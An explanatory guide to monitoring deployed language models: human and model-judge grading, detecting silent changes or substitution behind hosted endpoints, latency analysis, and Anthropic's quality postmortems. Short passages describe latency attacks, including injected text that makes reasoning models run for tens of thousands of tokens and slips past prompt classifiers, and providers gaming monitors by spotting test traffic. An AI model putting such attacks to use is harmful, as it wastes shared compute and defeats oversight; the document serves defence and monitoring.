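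| Answers checked | Errors found, on average | Accuracy in the sample | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 20 | 95% | 95%, ± 2.1 points |
| 400 with low confidence | 68 | 83% | None for the whole week |
| 200 from each group | 38 | 90.5% | 95%, ± 1.9 points |
| 20 high, 380 low | 65 | 84% | 95%, ± 5.0 points |

The weighted estimate multiplies each group's accuracy by its share of all answers and adds the results, so in the third row it is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 83%. Splitting the checks evenly finds almost twice as many errors as a random sample and gives a slightly better estimate. Too much targeting makes the estimate much worse, as in the last row, where 20 answers represent 8,000. Staff still have to choose answers at random within each group.

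Reviewers make mistakes too. If they mark 3% of correct answers as wrong and 3% of wrong answers as correct, an assistant that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right about 92% of the time. A change of reviewers can therefore look like a change in the assistant's accuracy. Having two people check some of the same answers shows roughly how large this effect is.

### Language models as judges

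Human graders are slow and expensive, so many operators use a language model to grade live answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that model judges tended to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, and it reported signs that some favoured their own answers. Operators can detect position bias by swapping the two answers and asking again. Position doesn't matter when a judge grades one answer at a time, but length and a preference for its own style can still affect the grade.

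Agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 95% of the shop's answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with accurate human reviewers 95% of the time and catches no errors. The shop needs two numbers instead, the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and the share of right answers that it fails. If these are 80% and 3%, and the assistant is right 95% of the time, the judge passes 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 20% = 93.2% of answers. The shop can then work backwards from the pass rate:

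accuracy = (pass rate − 0.20) / (0.97 − 0.20)

People still have to grade some answers to measure those two numbers. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 100 wrong ones, which is enough to measure the 80% to within about eight points. The shop has to repeat the grading if its customers start asking different kinds of questions, because a judge that is good at spotting errors about delivery dates may be worse with fabric care. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question for the field.

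An update to the judge can also create false drift. If a new version catches 90% of wrong answers but fails 6% of right ones, the pass rate falls from 93.2% to 89.8% even though the assistant hasn't changed. A more lenient judge can hide a real drop in accuracy. If the assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 91% while a new judge catches only 70% of wrong answers and fails only 1% of right ones, the pass rate is 92.8%, close to the original 93.2%.

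The shop can guard against both by keeping a few hundred old answers that people have graded and running the judge on them regularly. If the judge starts grading those answers differently, the judge or its instructions have changed. The shop should also record the judge's version with every grade, and run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

Even a stable judge can miss concept drift if it has no new information about the correct answers. After the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a judge that has only the old policy will pass every answer that gives the period as 30 days. The judge can catch the error if the shop includes the current policy in the judge's instructions and updates that copy whenever the policy changes.

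## Checking whether a hosted language model has changed

A shop that rents a language model, whether as its assistant or as the judge that grades the assistant, sends text to an interface and gets text back. The shop sees the model's name but not what is running behind it. The provider might replace the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or store them less precisely to save money (quantisation). It might also edit hidden instructions, change its serving software or send some requests to a different model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint, meaning one model as served by one provider, can pass every check of availability and speed even as its behaviour changes. Safety tests run before such a change may no longer apply.

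Asking for a fixed version of a model helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that behaviour had drifted under a model name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One of the paper's measures halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The paper recommends recording the date of each test as well as the model's name.

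### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At temperatures above zero, the server picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. *The Unseen Variable* describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

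Answers vary because of rounding and batching. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that answers vary mainly because batch sizes change with the load on the server.

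These differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. When the lab used routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Most customers can't choose those routines, so they have to measure the ordinary variation and look for larger changes.

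### Fixed prompt sets

The most direct check is for the customer to repeatedly send the model the same list of test inputs, called a fixed prompt set. The shop might write 200 questions like those its customers ask, record the correct answers, and send the questions every week with the same settings. The set should include some questions that the assistant ought to refuse.

Suppose the model always gets 160 of the questions right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is 90%, and two weekly scores must differ by about 4.4 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. If the shop wrote 200 new questions every week, the threshold would be about 5.9 points, because the difficulty of the questions would vary too. Asking each fixed question ten times lowers the threshold to 1.4 points, at ten times the cost.

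Scored tests can get expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A hosted model used to grade the answers can also change, so the monitor described in *MOSS* (2026) checks its scores for drift after every run.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The comparison led to a dispute about what it had measured.

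Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the paper's test of primality were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, none of the versions could really test for primes, so GPT-4 had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability. They made a similar objection to the paper's coding test, which failed any answer that contained more than runnable code and never checked whether the code was correct. The June version had begun to add other text to its answers.

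Chen and colleagues later tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found.

GPT-4's 84% in March may not reflect real ability. The composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so a rule that calls such numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts like this. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but at least one answer lists the possible divisors and then simply asserts that none works.

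Another of their tests is better evidence that the change mattered. GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers", which have a certain arithmetical property, in a given range. In March, it got 83.6% right when the prompt told it to work step by step, and about 27% without that instruction. In June, it did not follow the instruction and got 35.2%. The June version might still have been able to solve the problems, but a customer whose prompt relied on that instruction got far more wrong answers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break products even when the model's abilities are intact.

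A test should therefore record how the model answers as well as how it scores. On the prime number questions, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, which a chart of answer length would have shown immediately. The test also needs questions with different correct answers, so that a change in how the model guesses isn't mistaken for a sharp loss of ability.

### Comparing samples of answers

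Scoring each answer as right or wrong discards most of the information in it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the answers instead, so its method also works for tasks with no single correct answer.

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from a reference. This can be the model's published weights, run on the tester's own computer, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
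2. Collect the same number of answers from the endpoint, using the same settings.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match. "14 days" and "30 days" match at five of seven positions.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from these similarities, and compare it with the results of random shuffling, as in a drift test.

In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's wording). It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model. It detected a swap between different models every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

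Leshin and colleagues add up evidence over repeated checks. Each check sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into embeddings and compares their distribution with a baseline. When they changed the model, its version, its software or its numerical precision on their own server, the next hourly check detected the change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, because the answers changed little compared with their usual variation.

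### Log probabilities and near-ties

Log probabilities can reveal small changes from far fewer answers. Suppose the probability that an answer starts with a certain word rises from 50% to 52%. A tester who sees only the chosen words needs about 9,800 answers per window to detect this reliably. A tester who sees the log probability can detect its change from −0.693 to −0.654 in a few answers, if the rounding noise is smaller than the change.

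Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most probable candidates. If āᵢ is the average log probability of candidate i over several requests, and there are k candidates, the test statistic is

S = (1/k) × Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

Shuffling the old and new records shows how large S would be by chance. The researchers compared this method with two others on 290 versions of five small models, each altered by further training, added noise or deleted weights. In the table, AUROC measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones, and the cost is for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

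| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The test requires log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter. A one-token test also misses changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a tendency to stop early.

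Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the text alone by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. If the first token's logit is higher by d and the temperature is T, the model chooses it over the other with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

When d is zero, each token appears half the time. If an update raises d to 0.01, p rises only to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, answers that began with either token equally often before the update now almost always begin with the same one. If a prompt already makes one token clearly the most likely, the answer begins with that token before and after the update, so the prompt can't reveal a change this small.

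The software finds near-ties by sending many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three samples per prompt. On nine small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the closest other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one near-tie. A change may remove the near-ties, in which case the tester has to look for new ones.

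Both methods can often detect a single step of further training on a small model, so an alarm doesn't mean customers would notice anything. It makes sense to run one of them every hour and send the full set of scored questions whenever it raises an alarm. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently, so some test questions should look like ordinary traffic.

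### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also save money by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this routing dilution. If a tenth of the answers come from the cheaper model, any difference in the averages is a tenth of what it would be if all of them did, and a test that relies on averages needs about a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

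Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Their method requires the model's published weights, which they use to calculate how surprising each token is. The surprise is minus the log probability of the token, and each answer's score is

z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of surprise)

Honest providers use different temperatures, hidden instructions and repetition penalties, any of which can make a whole batch of answers look unusual. The software therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than a range of honest settings would produce.

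The researchers simulated audits of 200 requests, 10% of which a cheaper model had answered. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and used up to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected, answers of up to 30 tokens | Detected, answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller relative | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
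| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that a clean result proves little when the substitute is similar. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced, the test detected the longer answers from that platform only 7% of the time. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. But it rose to 26.9% for the Qwen developer's own endpoint when they left repetition penalties and similar settings out of the calibration. Testers therefore need to know which settings honest providers use before they accuse a provider of substitution.

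### What the tests have found in live services

Researchers have used several of these methods on commercial endpoints. The shares in the table aren't comparable, because the studies covered different services and used different definitions of a change.

| Test | Endpoints | Compared with | Found to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of answers, summer 2024 | 31 | Weights published by Meta | 11 |
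| Log probabilities, hourly for over four months in 2025 | 189 | The endpoint's own past | 29, with 37 changes |
| Near-ties, daily for 23 days | 53 | The endpoint's own past | 8 |
| Model fingerprints, unofficial resellers | 24 | The official models | 11 |

Providers rarely confirm changes. The researchers who tracked log probabilities asked four companies about suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Of the eight changes found with near-ties, one matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The provider Parasail also confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had moved to another company's hardware after a machine failed. These cases show that the alarms can be correct, but there are too few confirmations to work out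 how often they are false.

A statistical difference between endpoints is also a weak indicator of a difference in quality. On coding questions, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two endpoints' answers and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some differences in accuracy are large, however. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers claiming to offer well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of three resellers.

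A result like that shows that the reseller's service is worse, but not which model it uses. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only when an endpoint's fingerprint, a pattern typical of one model's answers, matches that of a specific other model. Even then, they treat the match as support for substitution, not proof, and make no claim about the reseller's intent. Other fingerprints use different clues, such as the limits of what each model knows (*KBF*, 2026).

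### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

A provider can also miss changes in its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some Claude models' answers worse in August and September of that year. Anthropic attributed the decline only to these faults and said it never lowers quality because of demand.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Fixed |
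|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 4–18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4–12 September |

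Misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share sharply, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

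The token selection fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the right one could be dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

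Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open the investigation that found the faults until late in the month. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also releases changes to a small "canary" group first, but a small group can easily miss a rare fault, and it couldn't have shown how far misrouting would spread after a later traffic change on 29 August. When complaints jumped that day, nobody immediately connected them with the change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback, which made it hard to find examples to study.

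A hypothetical calculation shows how hard the misrouting would have been to find in an overall score. It combines Anthropic's misrouting rates with invented accuracy figures of 90% for normal answers and 70% for misrouted ones.

| | Share misrouted | Fall in overall accuracy | Graded answers needed per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8% | 0.16 points | About 555,000 |
| Worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | About 1,600 |

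With the same invented figures, comparing the two kinds of server directly would have required only about 60 graded answers from each. Anthropic could have done this if it had recorded the server type with each graded answer. Customers didn't know which server had handled a request, so they couldn't make the comparison. A customer who sent 200 test questions in early August would have had one or two misrouted on average, far too few to change the score noticeably.

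Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live servers. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. It asked users to keep reporting bad answers because their examples had helped its engineers isolate the faults.

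## Reading latency, token counts and the length of agent runs

Customers of a hosted model can also measure how long it takes to respond, without knowing the correct answers or getting help from the provider. But a slow response has many possible causes, most of them unrelated to safety.

### Where the time goes

A request to a language model first waits in a queue until a server has room for it. The server then reads the whole input, a stage that engineers call prefill, and produces the first token of the answer. After that it writes the rest one token at a time. An agent repeats this at every step and also waits for its tools, so that

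latency = Σ (queueing + prefill + output tokens × time per output token) + Σ time in tools

The first sum covers model calls, and the second covers tool calls. Customers can't separate queueing from prefill because both finish before any output arrives. They therefore measure the time to first token, which includes queueing, prefill and network delay, and then the average time per output token.

The coat refund in the clothing shop's log took 4.6 seconds. The two tools took 1.5 seconds and the three model calls took 3.1. The customer saw the first words after 4.1 seconds, and the 120 visible tokens took another half a second, or about 4 milliseconds each. If the total rose to 9 seconds, the shop could break it down the same way to decide whether to contact the model's provider or the people who run its order database.

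If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the customer can't tell from a longer time to first token whether the model reasoned for longer or was slow to start. The customer can use the reasoning token count to tell the two apart.

### Percentiles and averages

Suppose a service answers every request in 2 seconds, and then a fault makes 1% of requests take 40 seconds. The median stays at 2 seconds. The mean rises to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.38 seconds, an increase that could easily be mistaken for the effect of heavier traffic. The p99, the time within which 99% of requests finish, also stays at 2 seconds, although it would jump to 40 if the slow share reached 1.1%. The fault shows up immediately in the p99.9, which rises to 40 seconds, and in a count of requests that took more than 10 seconds.

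High percentiles need a lot of data. With 200 requests, the p99 depends on the slowest two or three. Averaging percentiles from different servers also gives misleading results. Suppose one server handles 9,000 requests in 2 seconds each, and another handles 1,000, of which 50 take 40 seconds and the rest take 2. Their p99s are 2 and 40 seconds, which average 21, but the p99 of the whole service is 2 seconds because only 0.5% of all the requests took 40. Operators can avoid this mistake by storing the number of requests in each latency band and adding up the counts across servers.

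Rare slow calls are a bigger problem for agents. If each call has a 1% chance of taking 40 seconds, a run with 20 calls has an 18% chance of including at least one.

Timeouts can make latency look lower than it is. If the shop's software stops waiting after 30 seconds and logs only completed requests, the chart omits the slowest ones. Retries have a similar effect if the clock restarts with each attempt. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, which tested ten gateways to hosted models. They timed each request from the first attempt to the final success or failure, with up to 15 retries.

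### When lateness is the danger

In a vehicle or a robot, latency directly affects safety. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of ways to slow AI systems down, that a car that detects a pedestrian one second late may have detected them too late to act.

For such systems, average latency matters much less than the number of missed deadlines. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. Software that meets this deadline 99.9% of the time will be late about once every 50 seconds, which is probably harmless if the late pictures are scattered. Ten late pictures in a row would leave the car without new information for half a second, during which it would travel 15 metres. The operator should therefore count consecutive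 misses, and should measure the time from when the camera captures a picture to when the brakes respond.

According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slower model makes the whole system late depends on factors including the model's share of the total time and the slack before the deadline. Suppose the full path takes 80 milliseconds and the deadline is 100. Doubling the model's time makes the system late if the model accounts for 30 of the 80 milliseconds, but not if it accounts for 10. The consequences also depend on how the software handles a late result, for example by reusing the previous picture or slowing the car.

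Normal latency doesn't prove that a robot is responding. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single altered image made robot-control models ignore later instructions in 76.2% of cases on average. The researchers measured no increase in computation, so a latency chart might have looked normal while the robot stood still.

### What a change in speed may mean

For a chatbot or a credit model, latency is mostly indirect evidence. The table lists common causes of a change in latency, each with a second measurement that helps distinguish it from the others. A cache in this table is stored work from an earlier request, which lets the server skip most of prefill when a new request begins with the same text.

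| Possible cause | Typical effect on timing | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| More traffic | Later first token, mostly at busy hours | Requests in progress, and a test request at a quiet hour |
| Different hardware | Time per token changes for everyone at once | Scores on a fixed prompt set, which should stay the same |
| Compressed weights | Time per token falls or hardly changes | Log probabilities |
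| Another model | Time per token changes | A comparison of sampled answers, or a model fingerprint |
| Longer inputs | Later first token | Input token count |
| Cache misses | Later first token | Cached token count |
| More or less reasoning | Visible text starts later or earlier, at the same time per token | Reasoning token count |
| Retries | Some requests take two or three times as long | Number of attempts, and error codes |
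| A slow tool | Only runs that use the tool slow down | Tool spans in the trace |
| Inputs crafted to waste computation | A few requests take far longer than the rest | Tokens per request for each customer, and the inputs themselves |

A good first step is to divide the model's time by the number of tokens it produces. Suppose the time the model takes in an average conversation doubles from 3.1 to 6.2 seconds. If the output has also doubled, from 310 tokens to 620, the servers are working at the same speed and the assistant is writing or reasoning more. The shop should then look for an edited prompt, a changed setting or harder questions. If the output is still 310 tokens, the more likely causes are load, hardware or a different model.

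Token counts are themselves a signal. In tests by Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's own service used about 201,000 output tokens to answer a set of prompts with GPT-4o. One gateway used about 365,000 on the same prompts under the same model name, 82% more. Different instructions, different settings or a different model could explain this. Counts from two models aren't strictly comparable, because models can divide the same text into different tokens.

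Hardware has a large effect on speed. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran 16 small models on one computer. The models took 3 to 10 milliseconds per token on its graphics processor and 20 to 140 on its ordinary processor. Model size mattered too. On the graphics processor, a model with one billion parameters took 2.9 milliseconds per token, and one with nine billion took 9.9.

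*A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) found that compression made less difference to speed on a server's graphics processor than on other hardware, because every version was already fast there. A provider might therefore compress a model without its customers noticing any change in speed.

Inferring a hosted model's hardware from its speed is unreliable. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) found that time per token on the researchers' own machines clustered by GPU generation. A hosted Mistral model came close to the cluster for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, but a smaller Mistral model was slightly slower than that cluster. Providers can also sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates text at 2.5 times the usual rate.

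### Identifying a model by its timing

Models differ in speed, so several research groups have tried to identify them by timing, either alone or combined with other traffic patterns. Alhazbi and colleagues trained a neural network to identify ten commercial models from the timing and size of the data packets each model sent to a browser. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 85% on data from another day, 74% on a network in Sweden after training in Qatar, and 71% through a VPN.

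Simple averages would not have been enough to tell the models apart. When the researchers ran the small models in Qatar and received the text in Sweden, the average gap between packets was 57 to 176 milliseconds, depending on the model, but the standard deviation was 100 to 306 milliseconds, which hid most of the differences between models. They concluded that simple timing methods are probably impractical over the internet.

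*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure of 97.7% for a classifier that identified which of ten models had produced a response, compared with 10% for guessing. In a smaller version of the test, timing features alone reached only 66.5%, while features describing how the server grouped its text into bursts reached 94.2%. Those bursts partly reflect the software around the model.

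The conditions also favoured the classifier. The researchers ran the models themselves, and the classifier could choose only from the ten models it had trained on, so it would have misidentified any other model as one of those ten. Rewording the requests reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduced it to 75.0%. A customer that changes its own prompt could therefore mistake the resulting shift for a change of model.

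Lin and colleagues compared latency with a test based on the content of the answers. That test classified 98% of the answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-4o's. One gateway's latency was within about 12% of OpenAI's, but the test classified only 62% of its answers as GPT-4o's. Another gateway took roughly twice as long, and the figure was 93%.

The latency figures may be unreliable. On the mathematics questions, the slowest answer took about 46 times as long as the fastest at OpenAI and at each of the ten gateways. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely. Lin and colleagues treat latency only as a supporting signal, and Zhang and colleagues say that a difference in latency shows that a service departs from the official one but not why. Latency is still easy to measure, and a difference is a reason to run stronger tests, such as a comparison of log probabilities.

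Outsiders can exploit the same patterns. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models from the size and timing of packets. An operator should therefore treat detailed timings as sensitive when it exports them to a monitoring company, even if the records contain no text.

### Inputs crafted to waste computation

An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with many requests. In the latency attacks that Gu and colleagues survey, a single request of normal size can make the model do far more work than usual, so limits on the number or size of requests don't stop them.

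One target is the object detector, which proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares the boxes with each other to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Attackers who target reasoning models try to prolong the reasoning. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one innocent-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the shop's 4 milliseconds per token, 30,000 tokens would take two minutes. The text that causes this can also come from a web page or document that an agent reads, in which case the customer who made the request has done nothing wrong. *OverThink* (2025) notes that very long answers can delay other people's requests on the same servers, so the first complaints may come from customers unconnected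 to the attack.

The final answer may be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack. Token counts per request are more likely to reveal it. In one experiment, the attack got past three malicious-prompt classifiers between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time.

A hard limit on output can work without recognising the attack, but it has to apply before the stage that takes the most computation. In one test, researchers lowered the maximum number of objects that a detector could report from 300 to 10. Under attack, the number of reported objects fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applied this limit after comparing the boxes, so the result doesn't show that the detector did any less work. For a language model, a maximum number of output tokens limits the computation used to generate text, because each token takes one step. An instruction to be brief doesn't guarantee a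 short output, because the model may ignore it.

Limits can also remove useful output. A maximum of ten detected objects would discard real cars and pedestrians on a crowded street, and a token limit can cut off the answer to a hard but legitimate question. An agent also needs a limit for the whole run, since 20 calls can each stay within their own limits and still take too long in total. Operators should record how often requests reach a limit, because a sudden rise could mean an attack, harder questions or a model that has started to produce needlessly long output.

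### Faster but worse: Claude Code in spring 2026

Few operators set an alarm for a service that gets faster, but lower latency can accompany worse answers, as happened with the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, two meant to reduce latency and one meant to shorten the agent's writing.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Result |
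|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Code quality fell |

The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to reduce latency. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the "high" setting in February, and some users then waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, "medium" effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks, but with much lower latency and without the occasional very long waits. The company told users about the new default through a message in the program.

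Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather default to the more intelligent setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the server's cache would have expired, and resuming would be slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software also deleted the reasoning from the current task. As a result, the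 agent kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions.

The repeated deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cached tokens might have exposed the bug early if it had covered only sessions that had been idle for an hour. A chart of all sessions would have mixed the affected ones with the rest.

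The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in the final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

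Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, as the company's server faults had in 2025. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding its cause took more than a week. Anthropic says it was able to make the repairs because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

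The faults were in the product around the model, and Anthropic says that customers who called the model directly were unaffected. Sending a fixed set of prompts directly to the model would therefore not have revealed the faults. Sending the prompts through Claude Code would still have missed the caching bug if each prompt started a new session. To catch that bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, resume it, and ask about something from earlier in the session.

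After the repairs, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April. It said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's instructions. It also said it would give changes that might make the model less intelligent a longer trial and release them gradually.

### Measuring agent runs

Besides timing an agent's run, an operator can count its model calls, tool calls, and human approvals and interruptions. Each of these numbers can change for good or bad reasons.

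In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on how long agents run. It measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

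The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that any gain in the agent's capability was not the only cause. Users may also have trusted the agent more and given it more ambitious work. Anthropic suggests that the later fall may have come from a doubling of the number of users and a return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. A more capable model can also shorten runs by finishing the same job sooner.

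A long run may also mean that the agent is stuck in a loop. If an agent makes 120 tool calls in 40 minutes and 95 of them repeat an earlier call with the same arguments, it is probably stuck, unless it has a reason to repeat itself, such as checking whether a slow job has finished. The number of repeated calls is a better way to distinguish a loop from productive work than the length of the run. To tell whether a change in run length comes from the agent's ability or from users' trust in it, an operator can give the old and new versions the same tasks with the same permissions, and separately chart how often users let the agent act without approval.

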